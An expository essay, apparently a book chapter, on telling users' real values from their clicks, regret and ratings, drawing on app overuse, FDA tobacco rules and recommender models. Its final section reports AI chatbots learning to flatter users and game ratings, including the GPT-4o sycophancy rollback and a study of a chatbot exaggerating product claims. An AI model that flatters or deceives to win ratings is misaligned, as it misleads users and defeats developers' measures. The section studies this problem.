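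The user's regret may also have more than one cause. If the user watches for as long on Fridays as on nights before work, but regrets only 10 minutes of it on Fridays and 50 on work nights, lost sleep is a more likely explanation than shame.

The user's ideal might also exceed their actual use. For example, they might want to read for 30 minutes a night but manage only five. The researcher could put the book on the phone's home screen, open at the right page. If reading rises to 20 minutes, the effort of getting to the book was most of the problem. If it stays at five and the user says anonymously that ten would be plenty, the original ideal was partly meant to impress. If the anonymous answer is still 30, the user may sincerely want to be a reader but not find this book very appealing.

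### The last minutes and the whole product

Economists distinguish a product's *marginal value*, which is what one more unit is worth, from its *total value*, which is what all the units are worth together. A user's regret over the last part of an evening on an app is about marginal value, so it doesn't show whether the user would be better off without the app.

Suppose a user's first minute on an app is worth 8 cents more to them than the best alternative, and each further minute is worth 0.2 cents less than the one before. The value of another minute then reaches zero after 40 minutes and falls to −10 cents after 90. The user gains 40 × 8 / 2 = 160 cents over the first 40 minutes and loses 50 × 10 / 2 = 250 cents over the next 50. Compared with having no app, the user gains $1.60 by stopping at 40 minutes but loses $0.90 by continuing to 90.

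Suppose the first few minutes also bring messages from friends that are worth $2. The user then gains $3.60 from 40 minutes and $1.10 from 90. With or without the messages, 40 minutes is the best amount, and the user regrets the same 50 minutes. Regret over 50 of 90 minutes is therefore evidence that the user would prefer 40 minutes, not that they would prefer none. Whether 90 minutes is better than none depends on how much the early minutes are worth.

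A researcher can measure each value separately by offering the user one sum to watch ten minutes less and another to give up the app for a month. A company that knows only how much users would accept to give up the app for a month can't conclude that they value their last half-hour on it in the evening.

Smokers often face the opposite situation. Many wish they had never started, which is a judgement about the product as a whole, but they still benefit from the next cigarette because it relieves the withdrawal that earlier ones caused.

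### Smokers' lost pleasure

American officials have had to weigh these conflicting judgements. Federal agencies must estimate the costs and benefits of major rules, and in 2009 a new law gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over cigarettes. Rules that reduce smoking improve smokers' health, but they may also take away something smokers enjoy. Economists measure that enjoyment as *consumer surplus*, the amount people would pay for a product beyond its price. The FDA subtracted a share of the health gain, known as the offset, to allow for its loss. Levy, Norton and Smith (2016), in *Tobacco Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, trace how the figure changed:

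| Year | Rule | Share of smokers' health gains offset by lost enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Graphic warnings on cigarette packs, proposed | 50% |
| 2011 | Graphic warnings, final | 10% to 93% |
| 2014 | Authority over e-cigarettes, cigars and other products, proposed | 67% to 84% |
| 2016 | The same, final | No estimate |

$100 of better health counts as a net gain of $90 with an offset of 10 percent, but only $7 with an offset of 93 percent. The FDA based its original 50 percent offset on a suggestion by David Cutler, one of the economists who studied frozen French fries. Anti-smoking groups called the idea of an offset "wholly improper and inappropriate", and an economist hired by the tobacco industry called the method arbitrary.

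The choice of method could decide whether a rule appeared worthwhile. In 2011, the FDA also estimated the net benefit of the warnings from what smokers would pay for programmes to help them quit. The result was smaller than the FDA's highest estimate of the rule's costs. A federal appeals court ruled against the warnings in 2012 because the FDA had not shown that they would reduce smoking, so the court did not have to decide how to value lost enjoyment.

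### Regret about starting

The economists Frank Chaloupka, Jonathan Gruber and Kenneth Warner argued that smoking is not a rational choice, since most smokers start young and regret it. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Top Economists Tell FDA Its…* quotes a paper in which economists concluded that "nearly all" of the pleasure lost when people smoke less should not count as a cost. They argued that many smokers get little pleasure from smoking and smoke mainly to avoid withdrawal.

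Regret about smoking is common. *The near-universal experience of regret among smokers in four countries* (2004), by Fong and colleagues, reports a telephone survey of more than 8,000 smokers in the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia. About 90 percent agreed that they would not have started if they had to do it over again.

A later American survey found less regret. In *Regretting Ever Starting to Smoke*, Nayak, Pechacek and colleagues (2017) asked 1,331 smokers online in 2014 whether they would start again. About 71.5 percent said no, 8 percent said yes and 21 percent didn't know. Among those who gave a definite answer, about 90 percent regretted starting (71.5 / (71.5 + 8)). The option to say "don't know" could explain most of the difference, though Nayak and colleagues also point out that people may answer differently by telephone and online.

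Some of this regret may come from social disapproval. Fong and colleagues found more regret among smokers who believed smoking was not socially acceptable. But they also found more among those who worried about their future health or felt more addicted, so disapproval probably doesn't explain all of it.

Regret can also follow a reasonable gamble. In a model by Orphanides and Zervos that Levy and colleagues describe, people don't know how easily they will become addicted until they try. Suppose ten people try smoking, seven enjoy it for a year and stop easily, and three become addicted. A later survey of smokers would include only those three, who might all regret starting even if most of the ten were glad they had tried it. This explanation fits poorly with how people describe their first cigarettes. More than half of the smokers in the 2014 survey said that when they started, they hadn't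 thought about how long they would smoke.

How much pleasure a rule takes away also depends on whom it affects. Cutler and others argue that people who never start smoking don't develop a special taste for cigarettes, so a rule that keeps them from starting takes no enjoyment from them. For people who already smoke, regret about starting is less direct evidence than attempts to quit, because they can wish they had never begun and still find it hard to stop. FDA's *Tobacco Product Standard for Nicotine Yield of Cigarettes* reports that in 2022, 68 percent of adult smokers wanted to quit and 53 percent had tried in the past year, but only 9 percent had succeeded.

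If a cigarette mainly relieves withdrawal, most of its value to a smoker disappears soon after quitting. The FDA assumes that withdrawal lasts no more than 30 days and takes away the equivalent of about half a day in full health from a person with stronger symptoms. It values a healthy day at roughly $1,700, so the loss comes to a little over $900 per person. The estimate is rough because the FDA used the effects of anxiety disorders as a stand-in for withdrawal. But treating this relief as a pleasure that the person loses for life would clearly overstate how much the person loses by quitting.

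Researchers have tried to find out what smokers like about cigarettes by varying only the nicotine. Smokers liked the cigarettes less as the nicotine fell. They also gave higher ratings when told that a cigarette contained nicotine, whether or not it did. Their ratings therefore depend on their expectations as well as the nicotine. A lower rating also doesn't show how much they would miss smoking a year after quitting.

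### The case for counting it

Smoking can also be an informed choice. The economist Kip Viscusi, in comments that tobacco companies paid for, argued that smokers know the health risks and may even overestimate them. Levy and colleagues agree that most smokers know the risks, but add that they may underestimate how hard it is to quit. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy proposed a theory of "rational addiction", in which people can know that smoking now will make them want to smoke later and still decide that it is worth it. Reason Foundation's *Consumer Surplus in the FDA's Tobacco Regulations* urges officials to "not assume away part of the consumer surplus".

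Levy and colleagues propose estimating what smokers would buy if they were fully informed and rational, and valuing any change in smoking by that standard. They reject both using a fixed offset and ignoring lost enjoyment. Their method doesn't require deciding whether a mistake comes from poor information or weak self-control.

Their simplest model shows why no single percentage can be right. Suppose smokers ignore the harm to their health, which is worth *b* dollars a pack. They keep buying until another pack seems worth just its price, so the last pack is really worth *b* less than they pay. A tax of *t* dollars a pack then reduces purchases by *mt* packs, where *m* is the reduction for each dollar of tax. The health gain is

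*H* = *mbt*

Smokers first give up the packs they enjoy least, and then packs they enjoy more. The net gain is *b* on the first pack they give up and *b* − *t* on the last, an average of *b* − *t*/2. The total net gain is therefore

*W* = *mt*(*b* − *t*/2)

The tax payments themselves don't count as a loss, because the government receives what smokers pay. The offset is the share of the health gain that lost enjoyment cancels:

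1 − *W*/*H* = *t*/2*b*

If *b* is $2, the offset is 10 percent for a tax of 40 cents, 50 percent for a tax of $2, and 100 percent for a tax of $4. A small reduction in smoking takes away little enjoyment, but a large one can take away more than the reduction is worth. Likewise, the constructed user loses less by giving up the eighty-ninth minute than the tenth.

Estimating *b* is difficult because nobody can observe what the same smokers would buy without the bias. One approach is to compare them with smokers who seem better informed or less addicted. But those smokers may also like cigarettes less, in which case the estimate of *b* would wrongly include that difference in taste.

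### Cigarette taxes and happiness

Another approach is to see how people feel when the price rises. Rational, fully informed smokers can't gain from a tax that only makes cigarettes more expensive. But someone who wants to quit and keeps failing might welcome the extra incentive. In research that Levy and colleagues cite, Gruber and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan found in 2001 that people likely to smoke reported being happier when cigarette taxes rose, while other people did not.

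The comparison is between people likely and unlikely to smoke because a tax changes who smokes. Suppose half of all smokers rate their happiness at 6 and half at 4, for an average of 5. If a tax makes the less happy half quit, the average among the remaining smokers rises to 6 even if nobody feels any better. Following everyone who was likely to smoke avoids this error. People unlikely to smoke showed no similar change, which makes it less likely that the places that raised taxes were just becoming happier in general.

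The finding is good evidence that some smoking goes against smokers' own interests, and it doesn't rely on their stated regrets. It is less useful for setting an offset. An average gain could hide losses among smokers who are content and now pay more, and reported happiness may leave out other things smokers value about smoking. In the published version of their paper, Levy, Norton and Smith (2018) still call for separate estimates of what people buy and what they would buy without bias.

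### Official practice since 2016

The FDA has mostly stopped quantifying lost enjoyment. In 2016, it calculated how large the benefits of its rule would have to be to justify the costs, without estimating the actual benefits. *Tobacco Products; Required Warnings for Cigarette Packages and Advertisements* (2020) uses a similar test for new graphic warnings and estimates that the rule's benefits would cover its costs if the information were worth about one cent a pack.

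When the FDA proposed banning menthol cigarettes in 2022, it discussed smokers' lost enjoyment at length but declined to estimate its size, or even whether smokers would gain or lose overall. *Tobacco Product Standard For Menthol in Cigarettes* argues that no reasonable estimate would change the conclusion that the ban would do more good than harm. The FDA valued the deaths avoided from second-hand smoke alone at $467.8 billion, against total costs of $6.8 billion. Lost enjoyment would therefore have to exceed smokers' own health gains by about $461 billion to reverse that conclusion.

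The FDA took the same approach in January 2025, when it proposed limiting nicotine to levels that cause little or no addiction. It assigned a dollar value to withdrawal and to the time smokers would spend looking for substitutes, but not to lost enjoyment. It also treated smokers' regret as proof that their choices don't match their experience. That inference is too strong, because regret about starting can't by itself show how much a smoker would gain by stopping now.

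None of these rules has settled the dispute. The FDA withdrew the menthol proposal in early 2025, according to Tobacco Law Blog's *FDA Withdraws Proposed Bans on Menthol Cigarettes and Flavored Cigars* (2025). The tobacco researcher Jamie Tam suggests in Bloomberg Government's *Tobacco Industry Fights Biden’s Proposed Cigarette Nicotine Cut* that the nicotine limit may have become a lower priority. A federal appeals court upheld a delay of the 2020 warnings because the FDA had probably exceeded its authority, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Backs Delay Of FDA's 11-Warning Cigarette Rule*.

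A regulator of video feeds would find it harder than a tobacco regulator to avoid estimating lost enjoyment. Cigarette smoke kills people who don't smoke, which can justify a rule however much smokers lose, but most of the benefits and harms of a late night on an app fall on the person watching. The figures from Allcott and colleagues suggest that the harm from overuse is probably much smaller than the value people get from social media. A rule that removed only the last, regretted minutes could still help those users, but one that removed much more could easily do them more harm than good.

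## Estimating values from several measures at once

A company with millions of users has to infer what they value mostly from the clicks, ratings and survey answers it already collects, because it can't silence notifications for each user or arrange for each to take a week's break with five friends. These measures all reflect both people's values and their errors, and no amount of behavioural data can separate the two without further assumptions.

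### The same behaviour from opposite values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone does not determine what a person values, even if an observer knows what the person would do in every situation. They describe the person by a *reward function*, *R*, which measures how much the person values each action, and a *planner*, *p*, which turns those values into behaviour, biases included. The observer knows only the behaviour, π, so any pair for which *p*(*R*) = π is a possible explanation.

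Suppose the constructed user opens the app at midnight instead of going to sleep. Two explanations fit:

- The user values the videos more than sleep, and does what they value most.
- The user values sleep more than the videos, and does what they value least.

The second explanation can be extended to the rest of the user's life by reversing every value and assuming that the user always aims for the worst outcome. Any other set of values would also fit the observed behaviour, because there is always some planner that ignores those values and produces the same behaviour.

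Scientists usually reject absurd explanations by preferring simpler ones, a rule known as Occam's razor, but this rule gives little reason to reject the second explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both the values and the planner takes little more than two minus signs, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original.

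Some of the simplest explanations are also empty, such as "the user values doing exactly what they do". A reasonable explanation is longer because it must describe each bias in detail, including why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. A preference for simplicity would therefore favour the empty explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last step as a conjecture, and the length of an explanation also depends on the programming language it is written in. The point about reversed values is more secure, since any ordinary language can express a minus sign with very little code.

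People judge each other's values every day and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share *normative assumptions* about what others are likely to want and what counts as a sensible decision. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob, and her hand loses only if he holds the two missing tens. Bob has been playing very confidently, but Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and judge from the odds that he doesn't have the tens, or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has them. Watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards would help us tell which only if we assume that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

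### Using bets to find mistakes

Economists also need such assumptions, even when they study perfectly rational people. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, describe someone who would be happier without access to candy but never chooses to avoid it, because that would mean admitting they can't resist it. This person makes the same choices as someone who isn't tempted by candy.

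Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, propose stating reasonable assumptions openly and using them to infer values and mistakes together. The researcher starts with a preference that is hard to doubt, such as wanting more money, so that a person's bets reveal what they believe. If these beliefs are wrong, the researcher looks for a theory of the error that also explains the person's other choices.

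Suppose a coin has landed heads six times in a row, and someone asks for blueberries if the next toss is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. If they know that both results are equally likely, we can't tell from this choice which fruit they prefer. But if their earlier bets show that they think tails is "due", they must prefer blueberries, because they asked for them on the result they expect. Recognising this mistake makes it easier to infer what the person likes.

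People can also bet on their own behaviour. Suppose someone would choose exercise over television tomorrow if they had to commit in advance, and bets a small sum that they will exercise, but always watches television. The simplest explanation is that they overestimate their self-control. The constructed user could make a similar bet on stopping after 40 minutes. But if the user stops only on some nights, they may be betting to give themselves a reason to stop. Kőszegi and Rabin found no way to measure beliefs in such cases.

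Even a clear mistake can support opposite advice, depending on its cause. In an example from Kőszegi and Rabin, a pregnant woman plans to give birth without an anaesthetic and predicts that she will do so, but asks for one during labour. Her later choice is the better guide to her welfare if she had failed to imagine the pain, but her plan is the better guide if she lost her self-control. Researchers could study women who have given birth before and so know what labour is like, but experience may not be enough. Kőszegi and Rabin cite an experiment in which long-term heroin users offered less for a future dose of a heroin substitute when they had recently had a dose than when they were craving one.

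### Longer sessions that are worth less

Kleinberg and colleagues make a stronger assumption, that a user has a thoughtful self and an impulsive self, and that only the thoughtful self's preferences count. In their model, the user watches a series of items, each worth *v* on average to the thoughtful self until it has had enough. After each item, the thoughtful self wants more with probability *q*. The item also has a probability *p* of hooking the impulsive self, in which case the user watches the next one whether or not the thoughtful self wants to. *W* is the value of spending the same time elsewhere.

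The thoughtful self wants 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and the impulsive self then adds another *p*/(1 − *p*). The average session length, *T*, and its net value to the thoughtful self, *S*, are therefore

*T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

*S* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If *S* is negative, the user stays away. The table uses invented figures, with *v* = 1.5 and *W* = 1.

| Change to the feed | Items wanted | Extra items | Session length | Net value |
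|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Items that hold interest for longer | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Items that hook the user | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |

A company that records only session length can't tell the last two rows apart, even though one change made the user better off and the other worse off. If the company keeps making the items harder to stop watching, sessions lengthen to 15 items, where the net value is zero. Any further increase makes the user quit "cold turkey", so session length peaks just before the user leaves.

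A company can also use the model to choose what else to measure. If sessions get longer while fewer people visit, or if many people leave as soon as a suggested break interrupts them, the feed is probably hooking its users. Satisfaction surveys can show whether longer sessions leave people happier. The company can also compare how a new autoplay feature affects different kinds of video. If autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science, the gossip is probably harder to stop watching.

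In the model, the constructed user's overuse, which seems to count against the app, implies that the first 40 minutes of a session are very valuable. Suppose the user has one session a day, wants 40 one-minute clips and watches 50 more, so *p* is about 0.98. The model assumes that the thoughtful self foresees those 50 clips and opens the app anyway, so the first 40 must make up for them. This requires 40(*v* − *W*) to be at least 50*W*, which means each of the first 40 clips must be worth at least 2.25 times the alternative.

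This inference fails if the user opens the app each night expecting to stop after ten minutes. The model also assigns no value to the extra clips, which is hard to reconcile with the user enjoying the app slightly more than other leisure.

### One trusted signal

A company can pick one action whose meaning it trusts and use it to interpret users' other actions. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, call this action an *anchor*. They used the "See less often" button on Twitter's notifications as their anchor, assuming that people never press it on a notification they value.

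Suppose, with invented numbers, that people press the button on 10 percent of the notifications they don't value. If they press it on 60 of the 1,000 notifications they clicked on, there must be about 600 they didn't value (60 / 0.10) and 400 they did. But people may click to see what a notification is about before they reject it. If clicking raises the rate to 20 percent, the same 60 rejections imply only 300 notifications they didn't value and 700 they did.

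Milli and colleagues found that this made a large difference in three days of data from millions of users. The table shows the estimated probability that a user valued a notification, given what they did with it. The starting assumption was 50 percent.

| What the user did | Ignoring that people often look before rejecting | Allowing for it |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the notification | 32% | 65% |
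| Watched a video in the tweet | 25% | 77% |
| Replied | 57% | 93% |
| Stayed on the tweet for more than 12 seconds | 25% | 95% |

Staying on a tweet is a sign of dislike under the first set of assumptions but strong evidence of value under the second. Milli and colleagues preferred the second largely because its results made sense, so they were relying on their own idea of what people value as well as on the button. They also assumed that users valued half of the notifications the algorithm chose and none of those sent at random. They recommend further checks, such as comparing the estimates with surveys and seeing whether more people complain or leave when the company acts on the estimates.

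The method learns distinctions that would be hard to set by hand. A long stay in the app was strong evidence of value (91 percent) when the notification had brought the user there, but weaker evidence (64 percent) when the user was already in the app.

The choice of anchor also determines what "value" means. Twitter's "favourite" button is an imperfect positive anchor because people press it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation, as well as to show that they like something. Rejection is a clearer signal, but the hypothetical user may never reject the clips that keep them up at night, because each is pleasant enough at the time. A system anchored to rejections would then have no evidence that those clips are a problem.

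### Return visits

A company can also look at whether people come back. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) models visits as a mixture of impulsive and considered ones. In the model, instant gratification makes another visit more likely for only a short time, while useful content has a longer effect.

Suppose an evening of gossip clips raises the chance of a visit by 5 percentage points a day for a week, and an evening of cooking clips raises it by 4 points a day for two months. The gossip clips lead to 0.35 extra visits (7 × 0.05), and the cooking clips lead to 2.4 (60 × 0.04). A company that looked only at the first week would prefer the gossip clips.

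But addiction also brings people back, including smokers who wish they had never started, and milder habits can do the same. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, the bonus still reduced use weeks after it ended, so a slowly fading effect on visits may reflect habit rather than value.

Return visits are better evidence of what someone values when cues and habit are weak. If someone who has been away for two months and receives no notifications comes back to look up a recipe, an urge is less likely to explain the visit. Even then, the person may have come back because their friends are there.

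### Subtracting temptation

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, combine choices with ratings. They assume that each item has a lasting value to a person, *u*, and a temptation, *v*, which makes the person want it now whether or not it is worth having. (This *v* has nothing to do with the *v* in the two-self model.) They leave open what lasting value consists of, so anyone who uses the model still has to choose a standard. Both choices and ratings depend on *u* and *v*, but in different proportions:

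*C* = *au* + (1 − *a*)*v*

*F* = *bu* + (1 − *b*)*v*

*C* is an item's choice score, and the person picks the option with the highest *C*. *F* is the feedback score on which their rating is based. The weights *a* and *b* lie between 0 and 1, and *b* is larger because people usually think more carefully when they rate something than when they pick it.

To find *u*, multiply the second equation by (1 − *a*) and the first by (1 − *b*). Both now contain the same amount of temptation, (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)*v*, so subtracting one from the other removes it:

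(1 − *a*)*F* − (1 − *b*)*C* = (*b* − *a*)*u*

and therefore

*u* = [(1 − *a*)*F* − (1 − *b*)*C*] / (*b* − *a*)

A higher choice score now lowers an item's estimated value. If two items have the same rating, the one people pick more eagerly gets the lower estimate, because more of its rating must have come from temptation.

The estimate depends heavily on the weights. Suppose *a* is 0.3, and compare a very tempting item, D, with a less tempting one, E:

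| | Choice score | Feedback score | Lasting value if *b* = 0.8 | Lasting value if *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item D | 8 | 5 | 3.8 | 5 |
| Item E | 5 | 4.8 | 4.72 | 4.8 |

For D, with *b* = 0.8, the calculation is (0.7 × 5 − 0.2 × 8) / 0.5 = 3.8. If *b* is 1, temptation doesn't affect ratings, so *u* equals the rating and D ranks first. The ranking changes when *b* is about 0.95, so D is better only if temptation has almost no effect on ratings.

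Both values of *b* fit all four scores perfectly, so we can't tell from the scores which is right. This is a smaller version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. The estimate is also sensitive to rating errors when *a* and *b* are close. A one-point error in a rating changes *u* by 1.4 points if *b* is 0.8 (0.7 / 0.5), but by 7 points if *b* is 0.4 (0.7 / 0.1).

The equations also leave out other influences on ratings. If someone gives a documentary an extra point because it is respectable, the formula counts that point as lasting value and magnifies it.

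### A valuable film that nobody watches

Knowing which item is most valuable isn't enough to decide what to recommend. One of the paper's authors ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, from Netflix's DVD service and returned it unwatched four months later. The author finally watched it on a 15-hour flight, when there was little else to do.

Anwar and colleagues therefore estimate how much value a person will actually get after a recommendation, including when they ignore it:

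expected value = *P* × *u*(item) + (1 − *P*) × *u*(outside option)

Here *P* is the probability that the person picks the recommended item. Suppose a documentary is worth 8 to someone and they have a 10 percent chance of picking it, while a popular science show is worth 6 and they have a 60 percent chance of picking it. If they pick neither, they gamble online, which is worth 3. Recommending the documentary then has an expected value of 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.5, and recommending the show has an expected value of 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.8. The show is the better recommendation even though the documentary is worth more to them.

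If the person would otherwise study for an exam, which is worth 7, recommending the documentary gives 7.1 and recommending the show only 6.4. The documentary is now the better recommendation, mainly because the person will probably ignore it and study. A company that wants to follow this rule needs to know what its users would otherwise be doing, and may sometimes have to recommend something dull.

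A longer list of recommendations can also make people worse off. If the list contains only E, the user may pick it. If D is added, the user picks D instead because it has a higher choice score, and ends up 0.92 points worse off if *b* is 0.8. Showing people a wide variety of items to learn what they like also does harm, because some of the items will be tempting and bad for them.

Anwar and colleagues tested their recommender on MovieLens, which contains 32 million film ratings from about 201,000 people. MovieLens doesn't record which films people were offered or turned down, so they simulated these choices from the dates of the ratings. They assumed *b* was 1, estimated the other quantities, and then simulated 50 rounds of film-watching. The simulated viewers got more lasting value from the new recommender than from one based on ratings or one based on clicks.

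This shows that accounting for temptation and outside options can help if the model is right. It is weak evidence for the model, because the simulated viewers behaved exactly as the model assumes, and the researchers had already proved that their strategy is best for such viewers when the system knows enough about them. The assumption that *b* equals 1 is also the one that reversed the ranking of D and E. A real test would give some people the new recommendations at random and ask them months later what had been worth watching.

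The model suits services where people choose one item from several, such as Netflix. It is less suited to a feed that plays the next clip automatically, where recommending a clip nearly guarantees that the user will see at least some of it.

### Keeping several hypotheses open

A system can assign probabilities to several values of *b* instead of fixing one, and weigh the consequences of being wrong. Suppose *b* has a 60 percent chance of being 0.8 and a 40 percent chance of being 1. The expected value of D is 0.6 × 3.8 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.28, and that of E is 0.6 × 4.72 + 0.4 × 4.8 = 4.75, so E is the better choice. E stays better until the probability that *b* is 1 reaches about 82 percent, because wrongly choosing D loses 0.92 points and wrongly choosing E loses only 0.2.

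A system can also decline to recommend anything. In *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, Uğurel and Yabe (2026) propose two rules for apps that suggest places to go, where a bad suggestion can send someone on a long drive. Under the first, the app makes a suggestion only if the person is likely enough to gain from it after travel costs. Under the second, it makes one only if the person's expected regret, compared with their best alternative, is small.

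Both rules could apply to a late-night video feed. Suppose sleep is worth 4 points to the constructed user. D beats sleep only if *b* is 1, which has a 40 percent chance, so a system that requires an 80 percent chance of a gain wouldn't show it. E beats sleep either way. The first rule can be too cautious because it ignores the size of gains and losses. D would gain the user 1 point or lose them 0.2, which is a good bet if nothing better than sleep is available. The second rule accounts for these sizes. If D, E and sleep are all available, the expected regret is 0.55 points for D (0.6 × 0.92) and only 0.08 for E (0.4 × 0.2).

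That 0.08 is also the most that learning the true value of *b* could be worth for this one choice. If answering a question annoys the user by a tenth of a point, the system should recommend E without asking. But the answer may help with later choices. Over 100 similar choices it could be worth up to 8 points, which would justify a question or two.

Deciding what to ask is harder. Another rating would also reflect an unknown mixture of value and temptation. A better approach may be to show people where their choices conflict with a rule they accept. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck paid participants to report which rules of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to follow. Participants then chose between lotteries and could reconsider any choice that broke one of their rules. Many changed their choices to fit the rules, which suggests that they saw the original choices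 as mistakes.

A system could show the hypothetical user a record of the past month beside the rule "no videos after midnight" and ask which one the user would change. The user might keep the rule, or might limit it to nights before work. The question would need careful wording, because people's judgements about their own mistakes can shift under pressure. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which some participants changed their minds about what was rational after the researchers argued for one of the answers.

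A company also can't ask about everything, since surveys produce far less data than clicks do. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out when engagement is a good guide to value, and then using the plentiful data on behaviour accordingly. For example, a company could ask a random sample of users about pairs of items whose ranking depends on *b*, such as D and E, a month after they watched both. It would learn little from asking about pairs that rank the same whatever *b* is.

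## What happens when a system is trained on the chosen measure

After a company estimates what its users value, it usually trains a system to raise that estimate, which can make the estimate less reliable. A high rating is good evidence of a helpful answer when nobody is trying to win high ratings, but much weaker evidence after a system has tried many answers and kept producing the kinds that people rated highly.

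Economists know this problem as Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but this can happen wherever people reward a measure instead of the thing it stands for.

### Why a good measure stops working

Suppose the rating of a chatbot's answer is its usefulness plus its flattery. The existing answers all contain about 1 point of flattery, so an answer with 6 points of usefulness gets about 7, one with 3 gets about 4, and the ratings correctly rank them by usefulness. Training then produces an answer with 2 points of usefulness and 8 of flattery. It gets a 10, so the system learns to produce more like it. The ratings ranked the original answers correctly only because flattery hardly varied among them.

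A milder problem arises when a system can only choose among existing items. Suppose each item's score is its value plus an unrelated error, and both follow a bell curve, with standard deviations *σ*(value) and *σ*(error). An item that scores *m* points above average is then worth, on average,

*m* × *σ*(value)² / (*σ*(value)² + *σ*(error)²)

points more than a typical item. If the two standard deviations are equal, an item that scores 3 points above average is worth 1.5 points more. If the error's is twice as large, it is worth only 0.6 points more. The company gets less than its scores promise, but users still gain. They lose only if raising the score lowers the value, for example when praise replaces a correction the user needed.

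In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers use people's comparisons of answers to build a *reward model*, which scores each answer. In the usual formula, an answer that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73 percent chance of winning the comparison. Developers then train the chatbot to score highly, but subtract a penalty if its answers drift too far from those of the original model. The penalty is a partial safeguard because it keeps the chatbot closer to the kinds of answers people have rated, but it applies equally to drift towards flattery and drift towards usefulness.

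### Raising each measure without helping

A system can increase use with stronger cues, such as notifications with no news in them. A chatbot can similarly end an answer with a hint of what it could reveal next. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated a model in March 2026 to reduce "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…". The notes don't give a cause, but rewarding longer conversations would encourage such phrasing.

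Momentary ratings reward whatever feels good before the consequences arrive. If the hypothetical user asks at midnight whether an essay is ready to hand in, "It's excellent" will probably feel better than a list of faults, and the user will rate the answer a week before getting the mark.

How people judge an experience afterwards depends on what they remember and what they compare it with, and a system can influence both. An app could save the best clip for last, or tell the user that most people watch for three hours a night, which makes 90 minutes look restrained.

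A system can change people's stated ideals by persuading them. Suppose a company rewards its system for closing the gap between the user's 90 minutes of viewing and their ideal of 40. The system could help the user stop at 40, or it could convince them that 90 minutes is a healthy way to relax. Both would fully close the gap, but the second would do so without reducing the company's viewing time.

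### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. Three days later, it began to withdraw the update because the update had made the model *sycophantic*, meaning too flattering or agreeable. The model praised users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

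The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes an update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. In its early assessment, the company believed that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and the account describes no experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

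The company's tests before the release had looked good. A small group of users tried the new model, and OpenAI compared thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. But the training had also rewarded thumbs ratings, so flattery could improve both the training score and the test results. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' response and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

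OpenAI then promised to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the numbers look good. It also planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is harder to win with flattery alone because users have time to discover bad advice. But users who never discover it may stay satisfied.

### Preferring answers that serve people worse

Experiments can show whether users prefer flattery even when it harms them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), people talked to AI models about personal conflicts. Those who used a sycophantic model became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

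People did not choose which model they got, so this is better evidence than the high thumbs-up rates Sharma and colleagues found for risky conversations with Claude. Some participants may have been in the right, and not every relationship is worth repairing. But people can't learn which situation they are in from a model that agrees with everyone, and training on their ratings would still reward that agreement.

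Having an outcome they can check helps researchers find out whether a highly rated answer served someone worse. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used shopping, where a product either has the feature a customer needs or doesn't.

### Foresight and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues start from the fact that advice is often only as good as the decision it leads to. People who rate a conversation as soon as it ends have to predict how that decision will turn out, and the chatbot has just influenced their prediction.

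Let *U*(*s*) be how well things go for a person if the true state of the world is *s*. After the conversation, the person has beliefs *b* about *s*. The *foresight value* is the average of *U*(*s*) according to those beliefs. The *hindsight value* is the average of *U*(*s*) according to *P*, the predictions of a separate *world model*. A world model is an AI system that simulates what would happen next.

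Suppose a television has a 20 percent chance of having the screen a customer needs. A suitable purchase is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1. If the chatbot convinces the customer that the chance is 90 percent, the foresight value of buying is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The hindsight value is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Exaggerating can raise the foresight value, but not the hindsight value if the world model never receives the conversation.

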